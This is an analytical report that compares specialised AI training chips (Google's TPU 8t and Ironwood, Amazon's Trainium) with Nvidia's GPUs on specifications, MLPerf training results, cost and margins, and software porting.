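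GPU makers then used fewer bits for each number, as Google had done with its 8-bit integers. Nvidia's H100 added fast FP8 arithmetic and its Blackwell GPUs added FP4. Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, had no circuits for FP4 and ran it no faster than FP8, according to XPU.pub's *Google TPUv8*. Google followed Nvidia with TPU 8t, its first training chip with fast FP4.

XPU.pub wrote that developers use FP4 less often for training than for inference, but this is changing. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.0* reports that some companies trained in FP4 for an industry benchmark in June 2026. AMD (2026), Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, described its own FP4 training recipe as production-ready.

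### Current chips on paper

*Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives the specifications of Google's two newest chips, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. The last column of the table shows memory bandwidth divided by arithmetic speed. A chip with a higher figure can fetch more data for each operation, so its arithmetic units are less likely to be idle.

| Chip | FP4, petaFLOP/s | Memory, GB | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | Bytes per 1,000 FP4 operations |
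|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU 8t | 12.6 | 216 | 6.5 | 0.52 |
| TPU 8i | 10.1 | 288 | 8.6 | 0.85 |
| Nvidia Rubin, 4-bit training format | 35 | 288 | 19.2 to 22 | 0.55 to 0.63 |
| Nvidia Rubin, highest FP4 rating | 50 | 288 | 19.2 to 22 | 0.38 to 0.44 |

Rubin has 2.8 times the arithmetic speed of TPU 8t in its training format and about three times the memory bandwidth, so the two chips have a similar ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth. Judging by these specifications, the specialised training chip and the GPU are designed for similar work.

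Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* lists Amazon's targets for Trainium4 as ten times the FP4 speed of Trainium3, five times the memory bandwidth, twice the memory and twice the energy efficiency. Amazon had first promised six times the speed and four times the bandwidth. At the new targets, Trainium4 would have half as much memory bandwidth for each FP4 operation as Trainium3.

Nvidia is moving the same way. The Next Platform lists Rubin Ultra at 100 petaFLOP/s with 32 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, or 0.32 bytes per thousand operations. Stacked dies, which Nvidia plans for Feynman, are one way to bring memory closer to the arithmetic again.

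These specifications don't show which chip is more efficient, because efficiency is work per unit of energy and Google gives no wattage. Google claims only that TPU 8t does up to twice as much work per watt as Ironwood. Gupta and Mugazambi also use Ironwood as the baseline for Google's claim of up to 2.7 times the training performance per dollar.

### Why peak figures mislead

Vahdat writes that a TPU 8t pod of 9,600 chips reaches 121 exaFLOP/s, but he does not name the number format. The figure is for FP4, because 9,600 chips at the FP4 speed of 12.6 petaFLOP/s each reach 120,960 petaFLOP/s, or about 121 exaFLOP/s. He also claims nearly three times the computing performance of the previous pod, and most of that gain comes from the new format. XPU.pub reports that TPU 8t in FP4 is 2.7 times as fast as Ironwood, which puts Ironwood at about 4.7 petaFLOP/s. Gupta and Mugazambi write that FP4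 doubles the speed of the matrix units, so TPU 8t should reach about 6.3 petaFLOP/s in FP8. For a developer who trains in FP8, the gain over Ironwood is about 35%.

Even in the right format, a chip rarely reaches its peak speed. Between matrix multiplications it has to rescale values and convert number formats, and the matrix units may sit idle meanwhile. TPU 8t has stronger units for these steps so that it can do more of them while the matrix units are busy. The network also causes delays, and XPU.pub estimates that training can spend 30% of its time transferring data.

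Large training runs also lose time to failures. The chips in a run usually work in step, so one broken chip or link can stop them all. The developer then has to restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and repeat the work done since. Goodput is the share of a system's time left for useful work after these losses.

Google is aiming for goodput above 97% with TPU 8t, but has not published a measured figure. If each chip in a 9,600-chip pod failed once every five years, the pod would have a failure about every four and a half hours, and it could lose only about eight minutes to each one if goodput were to stay above 97%. Google's system detects faulty links and reroutes data around them, and optical switches rearrange the connections without human help. A system can have high goodput while its arithmetic units wait for memory, so 97% goodput does not mean 97% of peak speed.

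The shape of the network also matters. TPU 8t uses a 3D torus, a three-dimensional grid in which each row wraps round to its start. A message between the two most distant chips travels half the length of each dimension, which is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops in a torus of 8 by 8 by 16 chips. If Google arranged a full pod as 20 by 20 by 24, the message would take 32 hops.

This suits work in which chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours. Mixture-of-experts models are harder, because any chip may need to send a token to any other. For TPU 8i, Google built a different network, Boardfly, which connects 1,024 chips with at most seven hops between any two.

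A Rubin rack links its 72 GPUs through switches at 3.6 terabytes a second per GPU, compared with 2.4 for each TPU 8t. However, a TPU 8t pod links 9,600 chips, while traffic between Rubin racks has to use a slower network. Which arrangement is faster depends on how the developer splits the model across the chips.

### The latest MLPerf Training results

MLPerf Training, run by the industry group MLCommons, is the main public test of how fast whole systems train AI models. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* defines the measure as the speed at which a system trains a model to a set quality. The largest test uses DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token (MLCommons, 2026). The fastest systems finish in under two minutes because entrants train only part of the model.

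The latest round, v6.1, came out on 16 November 2026. The table gives DeepSeek-V3 times from *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, and from CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia GPUs. The last column is the number of chips multiplied by the time.

| Chip | Number of chips | Minutes | Chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin (CoreWeave) | 256 | 17.65 | 4,518 |
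| Nvidia Rubin | 1,024 | 4.14 | 4,239 |
| Nvidia GB300 (Google Cloud) | 256 | 31.96 | 8,182 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 1,024 | 8.03 | 8,223 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 10,240 | 1.38 | 14,131 |
| Google Ironwood | 2,048 | 5.03 | 10,301 |
| Google Ironwood | 4,096 | 2.62 | 10,732 |
| Google Ironwood | 8,192 | 1.70 | 13,926 |

Rubin is the fastest chip in the table. Its 1,024-GPU run used about 40% as many chip-minutes as the smallest Ironwood run. The comparison slightly favours Rubin, because Ironwood's smallest run had twice as many chips and larger systems lose more time to communication.

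Ironwood and the GB300 are much closer. With thousands of chips they used nearly the same number of chip-minutes, although Nvidia had more chips to coordinate. In the June round, 8,192 GB300s took 2.02 minutes, according to Nvidia, while the same number of Ironwoods took 1.70 minutes in November. But Nvidia's software has improved since June, as 10,240 GB300s used fewer chip-minutes in November than 8,192 did in June.

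The results also show that peak speed is a poor predictor of training time. The Next Platform rates the GPU in the GB300 at 15 petaFLOP/s in FP4, which gives Nvidia's 10,240 GPUs about four times the peak speed of Google's 8,192 TPUs, but they finished only 19% sooner. If Nvidia's run used FP8 at half that speed, its peak was still twice Google's. Google's Ironwood TPUs evidently use a larger share of their peak speed in training, even on a model that Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis says DeepSeek tailored to Nvidia's GPUs.

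Rubin's gains also fall short of its ratings. Its rated 4-bit training speed is 2.3 times the GB300's peak, but NVIDIA (2026) reports that Rubin was twice as fast per GPU on DeepSeek-V3 and only 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast on the other six tests.

Google's results were weaker on a new test of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises coding tasks and learns from the outcomes. Google took 18.02 minutes with 640 Ironwood chips, while CoreWeave took 22.78 minutes with 256 older Blackwell GPUs, so Google used about twice as many chip-minutes. Google's larger system probably explains part of the difference, because Nvidia's 1,024 Rubin GPUs took 10.44 minutes and also used far more chip-minutes than CoreWeave's GPUs.

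Nvidia had the fastest time on all seven tests and was the only chipmaker with results on every one. Twenty organisations, including Microsoft, Oracle and Google's cloud business, entered with its chips, according to Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*. About 80% of the entries in the main division, where everyone trains the same reference models, used Nvidia chips. This is good evidence that many companies can train models quickly on Nvidia's hardware. Only Google showed fast training on TPUs, and only on two of the seven tests.

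Google did not enter TPU 8t. *MLPerf Training v6.1* (Schilling, 2026) lists the largest systems in the round, and neither TPU 8t nor Trainium is among them, though the list is not complete. A chip's absence is weak evidence that it is slow. *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* (taekim) reported that Google left Ironwood out of an inference round earlier in 2026 and entered an older TPU instead. In November, however, Ironwood nearly matched the GB300 at training.

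Entering takes engineers' time, and a company that mostly uses its own chips has less to gain from publicity than one that sells them. But Google and Amazon now want outside customers, and there are no public training results for either company's newest chips.

### Separate chips for training and inference

Inference has two stages. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, so memory bandwidth matters most. Training is much more like prefill than decode, because it also processes long passages in large batches.

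Google's two chips reflect the difference. TPU 8i has three times as much fast on-chip memory as TPU 8t (384 megabytes against 128), a third more main memory and a third more memory bandwidth, but 20% less FP4 speed. It also has circuits that quickly combine results from many cores. TPU 8t has circuits that look up entries in very large tables, an operation that recommendation models need.

Amazon and Nvidia have gone further, with SRAM chips that don't use HBM. In Amazon's new system, Trainium3 does the prefill and Trainium3SR does the decode (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*). Amazon's Ergo model produces about 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with both chips.

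Nvidia's Groq LPU does a similar job. A rack of 256 LPUs can read its SRAM at 40,000 terabytes a second and do 315 petaFLOP/s in FP8. That is 127 bytes per thousand operations, more than a hundred times the ratio TPU 8t would have in FP8. But the whole rack holds only 128 gigabytes of SRAM, less than half the memory of one Rubin GPU. Training a large model on LPUs would take a very large number of them, because training has to store both the weights and the intermediate results for the backward pass.

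When another chip handles decode, designers can specialise the training chip further by giving it more arithmetic capacity and less memory bandwidth, as Google did with TPU 8t. But training chips are also taking on more inference work. Trainium3 now does prefill, and Amazon is designing Trainium4 for both training and inference.

Reinforcement learning also mixes inference into training, because the model has to generate answers while it trains. Google recommends TPU 8i for this later stage of training, so developers may use both training and inference chips to make one model. Rubin similarly does the heavy arithmetic and can leave decode to LPUs. This division of work makes GPUs and specialised training chips more alike, so either is less likely to be much more efficient than the other.

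### What would settle the question

XPU.pub wrote in April that MLPerf results for the new TPUs would show exactly how competitive they are. But times alone would not be enough to compare efficiency, because they don't include energy. Koparkar reports that Rubin does more than ten times as much work per watt as the GB300, but both are Nvidia chips, and the figure is for running an AI agent, not for training.

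A better test would train the same model to the same quality on TPU 8t, Rubin and Trainium4, and measure the electricity used by the whole system, including the host computers, network and cooling. Each company should be free to choose its number format and tune its software, as it would in practice. The test should cover at least two models, one of them not designed around Nvidia's chips, and several system sizes, from a few hundred chips to about 10,000. Goodput would have to be measured separately over weeks, because a two-minute run will probably finish before anything breaks.

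If TPU 8t or Trainium4 used less than about two-thirds of Rubin's electricity on both models, specialised chips would still be clearly more efficient. If their electricity use were within 10% or 20% of Rubin's, a developer would have little reason to choose a chip for its efficiency, and price and software would matter more.

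## What training costs on each kind of chip

The cost of a training run is the number of chip-hours it uses multiplied by the cost of a chip-hour. The hourly cost covers the chip, the servers and network around it, the building and the electricity, with one-off costs spread over the years the chip stays in use. The chip's price covers the cost of making it and the designer's profit margin. The clearest cost advantage of specialised chips is a lower profit margin.

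### What it costs to make a chip

Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to make, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. Memory accounts for $2,900 of this and packaging for $1,100. The two logic dies account for less than 15% of the total.

Epoch AI assumes that a TSMC wafer costs $17,000. About 64 dies the size of the B200's fit on one wafer, so if 60% of them work, each good die costs roughly $450. The rest of the $6,400 goes on power-delivery parts, assembly and packages that fail their final test. A failed package is expensive because its dies and memory can't be recovered. Epoch AI assumes that 5% to 35% of packages fail.

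Memory makes up a growing share of the cost of both kinds of chip. Epoch AI found that it rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025.

### Who takes the margin

Epoch AI also estimates what each chip costs its buyer. The last column divides that by the chip's capacity in H100-equivalents. (Epoch AI counts Blackwell as 2.5 H100s, slightly more than the 2.3 given earlier.)

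| Chip | Cost to the buyer | H100e per chip | Cost per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 1.0 | $25,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | $37,000 | 2.5 | $14,600 |
| Nvidia B300 | $43,000 | 2.5 | $17,000 |
| Google TPU v7 (Ironwood) | $11,700 to $13,000 | 2.3 | $5,000 to $5,600 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $5,900 |

The TPU and Trainium figures are probably what Google and Amazon pay their suppliers, so they leave out the cost of the companies' own design teams. By these figures, Ironwood costs slightly more than a third as much per H100e as the B200.

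Nvidia's accounts show how much of the difference is margin. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8%. Of every $100 that customers paid, about $25 went on making and delivering the products and $8 on operating expenses such as research and sales. That left an operating profit of $67, and a net income of $56 after tax and other items ($65.3 billion in total). Operating profit is the better guide to what a buyer could save by doing without Nvidia, because the buyer also avoids the part of the profit that Nvidia pays in tax. The buyer would save at most $67, and that much only if it designed chips as cheaply as Nvidia does and paid no other designer.

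In practice, hyperscalers do pay another designer. Broadcom and Marvell have about 95% of the market for helping companies design their own AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware, so there is little price competition. They don't publish their margins on individual customers' chips, and Huang's figure of about 65% comes from a competitor.

If he was right, a chip that costs $6,400 to make would sell for $18,300 at a 65% margin, 28% less than the $25,400 it would sell for at Nvidia's 74.8%. If the customer bought the memory itself and paid the 65% margin only on the remaining $3,500 of the cost, the chip would cost $12,900, close to Epoch AI's estimate for Ironwood. Ironwood has as much memory as the B200 and is also made from two dies, so it probably costs at least as much to make. If so, Google's suppliers together would keep at most about half of what Google pays, compared with about 80%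 for Nvidia on a B200.

The B200 margin flatters Nvidia a little. Most of its Blackwell revenue comes from larger assemblies, on which Epoch AI expects lower margins.

### From the price of a chip to the cost of an hour

SemiAnalysis put the total cost of a GB300 at $2.31 per chip-hour and a Trainium3 at $1.05, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026). These totals include depreciation, electricity and data-centre space.

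At $2.31 an hour, a GB300 costs about $20,200 a year. If the GPU costs $43,000 and lasts four years, it accounts for $10,750 of that. The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* puts a GB300's power use at 2.55 kilowatts, including its share of everything around it. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $1,800 a year. That leaves roughly $7,700 for host computers, the network, the building, staff and financing.

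An owner who kept the GPU for six years would pay $7,200 a year for it instead of $10,750. High rents for old Hopper chips suggest that GPUs stay useful for a long time while compute is scarce.

Companies can also save money on the network without changing the chip. MarketBeat reports that Amazon says a new way of connecting its data centre equipment uses 69% fewer routers and costs 27% less.

### When a custom design pays for itself

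If a chip generation costs D dollars to design and each chip saves its owner S dollars compared with buying the same capacity in GPUs, the project breaks even after D ÷ S chips.

Google and Amazon don't publish what it costs them to design a generation of chips, so the design costs below are assumptions. Nvidia's accounts give a rough ceiling. It brings out a new generation every year, and its operating expenses for the whole company were $9.2 billion in the quarter, or about $37 billion a year. A company that designs AI chips mainly for its own data centres should need far less.

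The savings per chip are partly based on Epoch AI's estimates. Buying one Ironwood chip's capacity as B200s would cost Google about $34,000, so each Ironwood saves roughly $20,000. Each Trainium2 saves about $6,000 on the same basis. The $2,000 column is for a chip that does less work than its rating suggests.

| Design cost | Saving of $2,000 a chip | Saving of $6,000 a chip | Saving of $20,000 a chip |
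|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 250,000 chips | 83,000 chips | 25,000 chips |
| $2 billion | 1 million chips | 333,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
| $10 billion | 5 million chips | 1.7 million chips | 500,000 chips |

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon had received about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. A saving of $6,000 per chip would total $15 billion, enough to cover any design cost in the table. A developer that needs 50,000 chips would break even only if the design were cheap and the saving per chip were large.

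A chip that arrives late can lose most of its cost advantage. Google received about 665,000 TPU v5p chips between late 2023 and mid-2025. Each saved a little over $5,000 compared with the H100, or about $3.6 billion in total. But the B200 offers the same capacity for about 40% less, and compared with it each TPU saved less than $800, or about $500 million at most across the generation. Huang's argument about Nvidia's yearly release pace therefore applies to cost too.

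### Measured and claimed advantages

Only one test in this table comes from an organisation that doesn't design or use the winning chip. Odyssey, a start-up that builds models of the physical world, trained a model on Trainium3.

| Chip | Compared with | Claimed advantage | Task | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium3 | Nvidia GB300 | up to 2.28 times the performance per dollar | running models | SemiAnalysis |
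| Trainium3 | not named | 3.5 times the performance per dollar | training | Odyssey |
| Trainium chips | not named | costs up to 50% lower | training and running models | Amazon |
| TPU 8t | Ironwood | up to 2.7 times the performance per dollar | training | Google |
| TPU v6e | Nvidia H100 | about 4 times the performance per dollar | language models | Google |
| Nvidia GB300 | Nvidia Hopper | up to 35 times lower cost per token | running models | Nvidia |

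SemiAnalysis tested the chips by replaying real coding-agent sessions. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) reports that Trainium3 beat every chip except Rubin on performance per dollar at every response speed. The test was not fully independent, because Amazon submitted the first results itself (Faisal, 2026, *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark*), and Chen and colleagues thank Amazon's engineers for helping to validate their experiments.

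Trainium3's advantage came almost entirely from its chip-hour, which cost 2.2 times less, since each chip was only 4% faster. The result also depends on response speed. *Собственный ИИ-ускоритель Amazon Trainium3 обошёл Nvidia по экономике генерации токенов* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, gives SemiAnalysis's estimated profit margins for a company selling the output at 135 tokens a second per user as 73.5% on Trainium3 and 53% on the GB300. At those margins, Trainium3 produces about 1.8 times the output per dollar.

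This result probably doesn't carry over to training, which relies less on memory bandwidth. Trainium3 has about 60% of the GB300's memory bandwidth, but only about half of Blackwell's arithmetic speed in FP8 and 17% of the GB300's in FP4. Trainium3 therefore offers only about 10% more arithmetic per dollar than Blackwell in FP8, and in FP4 the GB300 offers 2.7 times as much per dollar as Trainium3. Trainium3 was also slower at prefill, the stage of inference most like training, taking 4.5 seconds to produce its first token against 1.8 seconds for the GB300.

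Odyssey's figure is for training, but its chief executive, Oliver Cameron, gave it at Amazon's conference, and MarketBeat's account includes no baseline. In June, Odyssey's tools ran on Nvidia's H200 and B200, according to The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026). A gain of 3.5 times over the Hopper-generation H200 would be much less impressive than the same gain over a Rubin. Amazon is also an investor in Odyssey and its preferred cloud provider, although the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD have also invested.

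A company's comparisons with its own previous generation show progress, but not which company's chip is cheaper. Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* advertises 4.4 times the computing performance of a Trainium2 server. Each chip is only about twice as fast, and the rest comes from putting more chips in the server. The announcement gives the gain in energy efficiency as fourfold in one place and 40% in another.

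Nvidia makes similar claims. The 35-fold saving that Eassa reports in *New SemiAnalysis InferenceX Data Shows NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra Delivers up to 50x* applies when users need very fast responses, which is where the GB300's lead over Hopper is largest.

Google's comparison of TPU v6e with the H100 depends on rental prices. Google rents the TPU for $2.70 an hour. If both chips reached the same share of their rated speed, a fourfold cost advantage would imply an H100 price of about $11.60 an hour, five times what it costs to own and run a newer GB300. A customer choosing between the two on Google's cloud may save that much, but the figure is a poor guide to the cost of the chips themselves.

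According to Tom's Hardware, Google claims that an Ironwood chip costs it 44% less to own and run than a GPU in a GB200 server. In November's MLPerf results, Ironwood used about as many chip-minutes as the GB300 in the largest runs and 25% more in smaller ones. By these figures, if a GB300 costs the same per hour as a GB200, training on Ironwood is 30% to 45% cheaper for Google than on the GB300. Outside customers would save less, because they also pay Google's markup.

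Rubin may already have removed this lead. Ironwood needed about 2.4 times as many chip-minutes as Rubin, so training on Rubin is cheaper, even for Google, if a Rubin chip-hour costs less than about 1.4 times what a GB200 chip-hour costs.

### Whether Nvidia could cut its prices

Nvidia has plenty of room to cut prices. If it had sold everything at half price in the October quarter, it would still have made an operating profit of about $19 billion on revenue of $58 billion.

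Halving the GPU's price would lower the GB300's hourly cost only from $2.31 to about $1.70, because the building, power and other equipment would cost the same. Trainium3 would still run models at about 1.7 times the GB300's performance per dollar, but Ironwood's advantage in training would shrink to between 5% and 25%. Near 5%, a developer might not think it worth moving its code.

But Nvidia seems more likely to raise prices. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71% or 72% this quarter because it is absorbing higher component costs on existing orders. It plans new prices for its next fiscal year to recover some of that. When an analyst asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its market share against custom chips, Kress avoided a direct answer.

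Nvidia has little reason to cut prices while demand exceeds supply. Even Amazon plans to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years, according to Haranas (2026) in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*. Price cuts are more likely if the shortage ends, and a hyperscaler that has already paid to design its own chip could then save less by using it.

### Whether a faster chip saves on power and buildings

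Nvidia also argues that an expensive chip can be the cheaper choice if it does more work in the same building on the same power supply. At ordinary costs the saving is small, because electricity is about 9% of the GB300's hourly cost. A chip that did the same work on half the power would save about 10 cents an hour.

The argument for a more power-efficient chip is much stronger when the owner can't get more power. Each megawatt supplies only about 390 GB300s, and a chip that does twice as much per watt doubles what the site can train. The extra output is worth far more than the electricity the chip saves.

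This reply favours GPUs only if they do more training per watt, and the GB300 probably doesn't. Epoch AI lists rated power of 960 watts for Ironwood and 1,400 watts for the B300, the GPU in the GB300. Multiplying these ratings by the MLPerf chip-minutes gives Ironwood 14% to 32% lower energy use for the same training job, counting only the chips. Rubin would use less energy than Ironwood if it drew under about 2,300 watts.

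OpenAI claims an even larger advantage for Jalapeño, the chip it designed with Broadcom, reporting 1.5 to 1.9 times the output per kilowatt of the GB200 and GB300. However, Jalapeño runs models but does not train them, and OpenAI did not compare it with Rubin.

### What is missing on training costs

No company has published the full cost of training the same model to the same quality on both a specialised chip and a current Nvidia GPU. The nearest public evidence combines MLPerf times with Google's claim about its own costs, and it covers only Ironwood. The full cost would also include hours lost to failures and engineers' time spent adapting the code. Chen and Patel (2026), in *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, spent a couple of weeks with Trainium3's training software and liked it, but they hit bugs and judged it far less mature than CUDA.

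Knowing what outside buyers pay would help almost as much. As Google and Amazon start selling their chips outright, customers will be able to compare quotes that include the seller's profit. If either company charged margins close to Nvidia's, it would keep most of the saving. A developer such as Anthropic, which buys from several suppliers, would then gain mainly by using competing offers to negotiate.

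## Software and changing model designs

The time engineers need to move a training program from one kind of chip to another depends on the layers of software between a researcher's code and the chip.

### From a researcher's code to the chip

Researchers write models in a framework, a library of ready-made parts for neural networks. The most common is PyTorch, which Meta started in 2016. UA.News' *Google open-sources TorchTPU to run PyTorch on its AI chips* cites an estimate that 85% of AI applications use it. Google's own developers mostly use JAX instead.

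The compiler, which sits below the framework, translates the model into instructions for the chip. It also merges small steps into larger ones so that the chip fetches data less often. Google's compiler is XLA, and Amazon's is part of its Neuron software package. Many of the instructions come from kernels, short programs that each carry out one operation on one type of chip. Engineers tune the most heavily used kernels by hand. Communication libraries, such as Nvidia's NCCL, move data between chips.

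CUDA is Nvidia's platform for the layers below the framework. It includes extensions to ordinary programming languages, debugging tools and more than 1,000 optimised libraries. Ian Buck, who led its development, says in Computer Weekly's *CUDA at 20* that Nvidia changed the C language as little as possible so that programmers could move only the slowest part of a program to a GPU. Nvidia spent billions on CUDA and made no money from it for ten years. Code written for the first version still runs on Rubin.

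CUDA code does not run on a TPU or Trainium, and translating it line by line would not make it fast. *KForge* (2026), a paper on AI-written kernels, describes porting a kernel as "rarely a syntactic translation". A good GPU kernel divides the work among thousands of threads and keeps recent numbers in caches, the GPU's small, fast memories. A TPU has no thread scheduler and no caches of that kind, so the same operation needs a different plan.

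Most researchers never write CUDA code, because PyTorch calls it for them. But Nvidia's engineers have spent years making PyTorch fast on GPUs, while Google tuned its software around JAX. In December 2025, Business Standard's *Google works to erode Nvidia's software advantage with Meta's help* reported that most developers could not get TPUs to match the performance of Nvidia's GPUs without significant extra engineering.

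### One attention layer on two chips

An attention layer gives each token three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies queries by keys to score how much each token matters to the others, turns the scores into proportions, and mixes the values in those proportions. Many "heads" do this in parallel, each on its own slice of the numbers.

In PyTorch, a calculation can be a single line of code. On a GPU, PyTorch looks up the operation and calls a tuned CUDA kernel. A developer who wants more speed can have PyTorch compile the whole model, and its compiler, Inductor, generates new kernels for that model.

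The route to a TPU starts with the same line. Basile, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *TorchTPU*, describe Google's new software for running PyTorch on its chips:

1. The developer changes the name of the device in the program to "tpu".
2. PyTorch records the model as a graph of operations.
3. TorchTPU translates each operation into StableHLO, a format for matrix operations that XLA understands.
4. XLA compiles the graph into a TPU program and schedules the matrix multiplications to overlap with transfers between chips.

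If the developer has replaced the standard attention code with a custom CUDA kernel, the translation fails at that point. Someone has to rewrite the kernel, usually in Pallas, Google's language for TPU kernels.

Passages of varying length cause another problem because XLA compiles for fixed sizes. When the size changes, XLA may have to recompile while the chips sit idle. Developers can instead pad every passage to a standard length, but padding 1,100 tokens to 2,048 wastes almost half the arithmetic. Basile and colleagues were still working on this problem in April 2026.

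Google's earlier tool, PyTorch/XLA, also required every chip to run identical code. PyTorch programs often have one process do a little extra work, such as keeping logs. Developers had to find and remove these differences, but TorchTPU can run code that contains them.

A program can also be correct and still run slowly. Many models fix the width of each attention head at 64 numbers, but current TPUs multiply most efficiently at widths of 128 or 256. A block 64 numbers wide would fill only a quarter of a grid 256 cells wide. Changing the head width takes a small edit before training starts, but afterwards it requires retraining the model. Porting is therefore easier for a developer who is about to train a new model than for one who wants to keep training an old one.

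### A chip is a bet on future models

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, estimates that a new chip typically takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop. Leading accelerators probably cost far more to develop now. She adds that a chip pays off only if it is used for more than three years. A chip started in early 2027 would be ready in 2029 or 2030, so its designers would need to guess what models will look like in 2032 or later.

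Chip designers can safely assume that models will keep using matrix multiplication over that period, but choosing a network between chips is riskier. The torus in Google's training pods, which links each chip only to its neighbours, works well for adding up corrections from many chips. Each chip passes a partial sum to the next one around a ring, so data travels only one link at a time.

Mixture-of-experts models break this pattern. For example, according to Xie and colleagues, Amazon's Ergo sends each token to 8 of 256 experts in a layer, plus one that all tokens share. The experts are on different chips, so tokens must be sent to them over the network and the results sent back.

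On a torus, a token sent to a distant chip passes through the chips in between and uses capacity on every link along the way. The average trip is a quarter of the way round each ring. In a torus of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, that is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 links. Spreading data evenly to all chips therefore uses about eight times as much link capacity per byte as passing it to a neighbour. The number of tokens sent to each expert also changes at every step, which makes transfers harder for a compiler to plan in advance.

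Google partly solved this problem with SparseCores, the table-lookup circuits already in its training chips. Sorting tokens by expert and gathering the results is similar to looking up table entries, according to StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish*. JAX also gained an operation that lets each chip send a different amount of data to each of the others.

Google kept the torus for TPU 8t because most training traffic still travels in rings. Ironwood also uses a torus and did well on DeepSeek-V3 in MLPerf, so changes in model design have not made TPUs unsuitable for training.

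### The hardware lottery

Hooker argues more broadly that hardware shapes research as well as following it. An idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives.

Her best example is neural networks. Researchers had the main ideas by the 1980s, including backpropagation, the method behind the backward pass. But the processors of the time were bad at matrix multiplication, and most scientists did not see deep networks as promising until about three decades later. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs.

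Hooker also gives an example of a design that may have lost out because of hardware. Capsule networks, which were designed to recognise images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. This is weaker evidence, because capsule networks might have failed anyway. Hooker admits that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware.

The hardware lottery protects GPUs because most researchers test their ideas on them. An idea that runs badly on a GPU is often abandoned, so the ideas that spread tend to suit GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that this also speeds up research, because many people work on ideas they can try immediately.

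But the same process would protect any chip that a frontier developer adopted. If a company's researchers run all their experiments on TPUs, they will mostly keep ideas that work well on TPUs. After a few generations, the company's models might need extra work to run on GPUs. This weakens Huang's argument that models change too quickly for specialised chips, because a developer with its own chips can steer its models towards designs that suit them.

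A competitor could gain an advantage by finding a much better model design that those chips handle badly. One candidate is sparsity, which saves computation by setting many of a model's weights to zero. Nvidia's Tensor Cores can skip two zeros in every four weights, which in theory doubles their speed. Trainium2 and Trainium3 can also skip zeros in a regular pattern. Google left this feature out of its TPUs because the cells of a systolic array work in lockstep, and skipping zeros would require extra circuits or cause delays. If frontier developers started training sparse models, Google would be at a disadvantage until it changed its chip design.

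Capsule networks ran badly on both GPUs and TPUs. Both chips work best on large matrix multiplications, so choosing between them probably affects which model designs succeed much less than choosing either over an ordinary processor does.

### Signs that the barrier is falling

In 2020, VentureBeat's *Google's Cloud TPUs now better support PyTorch* reported that PyTorch/XLA, after two years of work, could run most PyTorch programs on TPUs with "minimal modifications". Five years later, companies interested in TPUs still saw the software as a bottleneck.

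Google made TorchTPU open source in October 2026, and Help Net Security's *Google open-sourced TorchTPU, so PyTorch on TPUs just got a lot easier* (2026) reports that Meta already uses it in production for language models, advertising and recommendations. In Google's training test, Ironwood chips reached up to 52% of their peak arithmetic speed, and performance grew almost in proportion to the number of chips, up to 8,192. However, the test model, Qwen 3 8B, has only 8 billion parameters and is not a mixture of experts, so it avoids the most demanding traffic between chips.

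Amazon is slightly behind. Its equivalent, TorchNeuron, was in private beta in December 2025 and is now open source and in public beta, according to Amazon's guide *What is TorchNeuron?* Amazon has also promised to contribute code to PyTorch itself that separates some functions from Nvidia's chips. But the SemiAnalysis engineers who tried Trainium3's training software this year still ran into bugs.

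Open serving software, which runs finished models for users, has moved faster. The popular serving program vLLM runs PyTorch models on TPUs without code changes, according to Google's engineers on the project's blog. Its rival SGLang has been in public preview on Trainium since 12 November, according to AWS (2026). These ports also help with reinforcement learning, but TPU support in VeRL, a widely used reinforcement learning framework, is still in preview.

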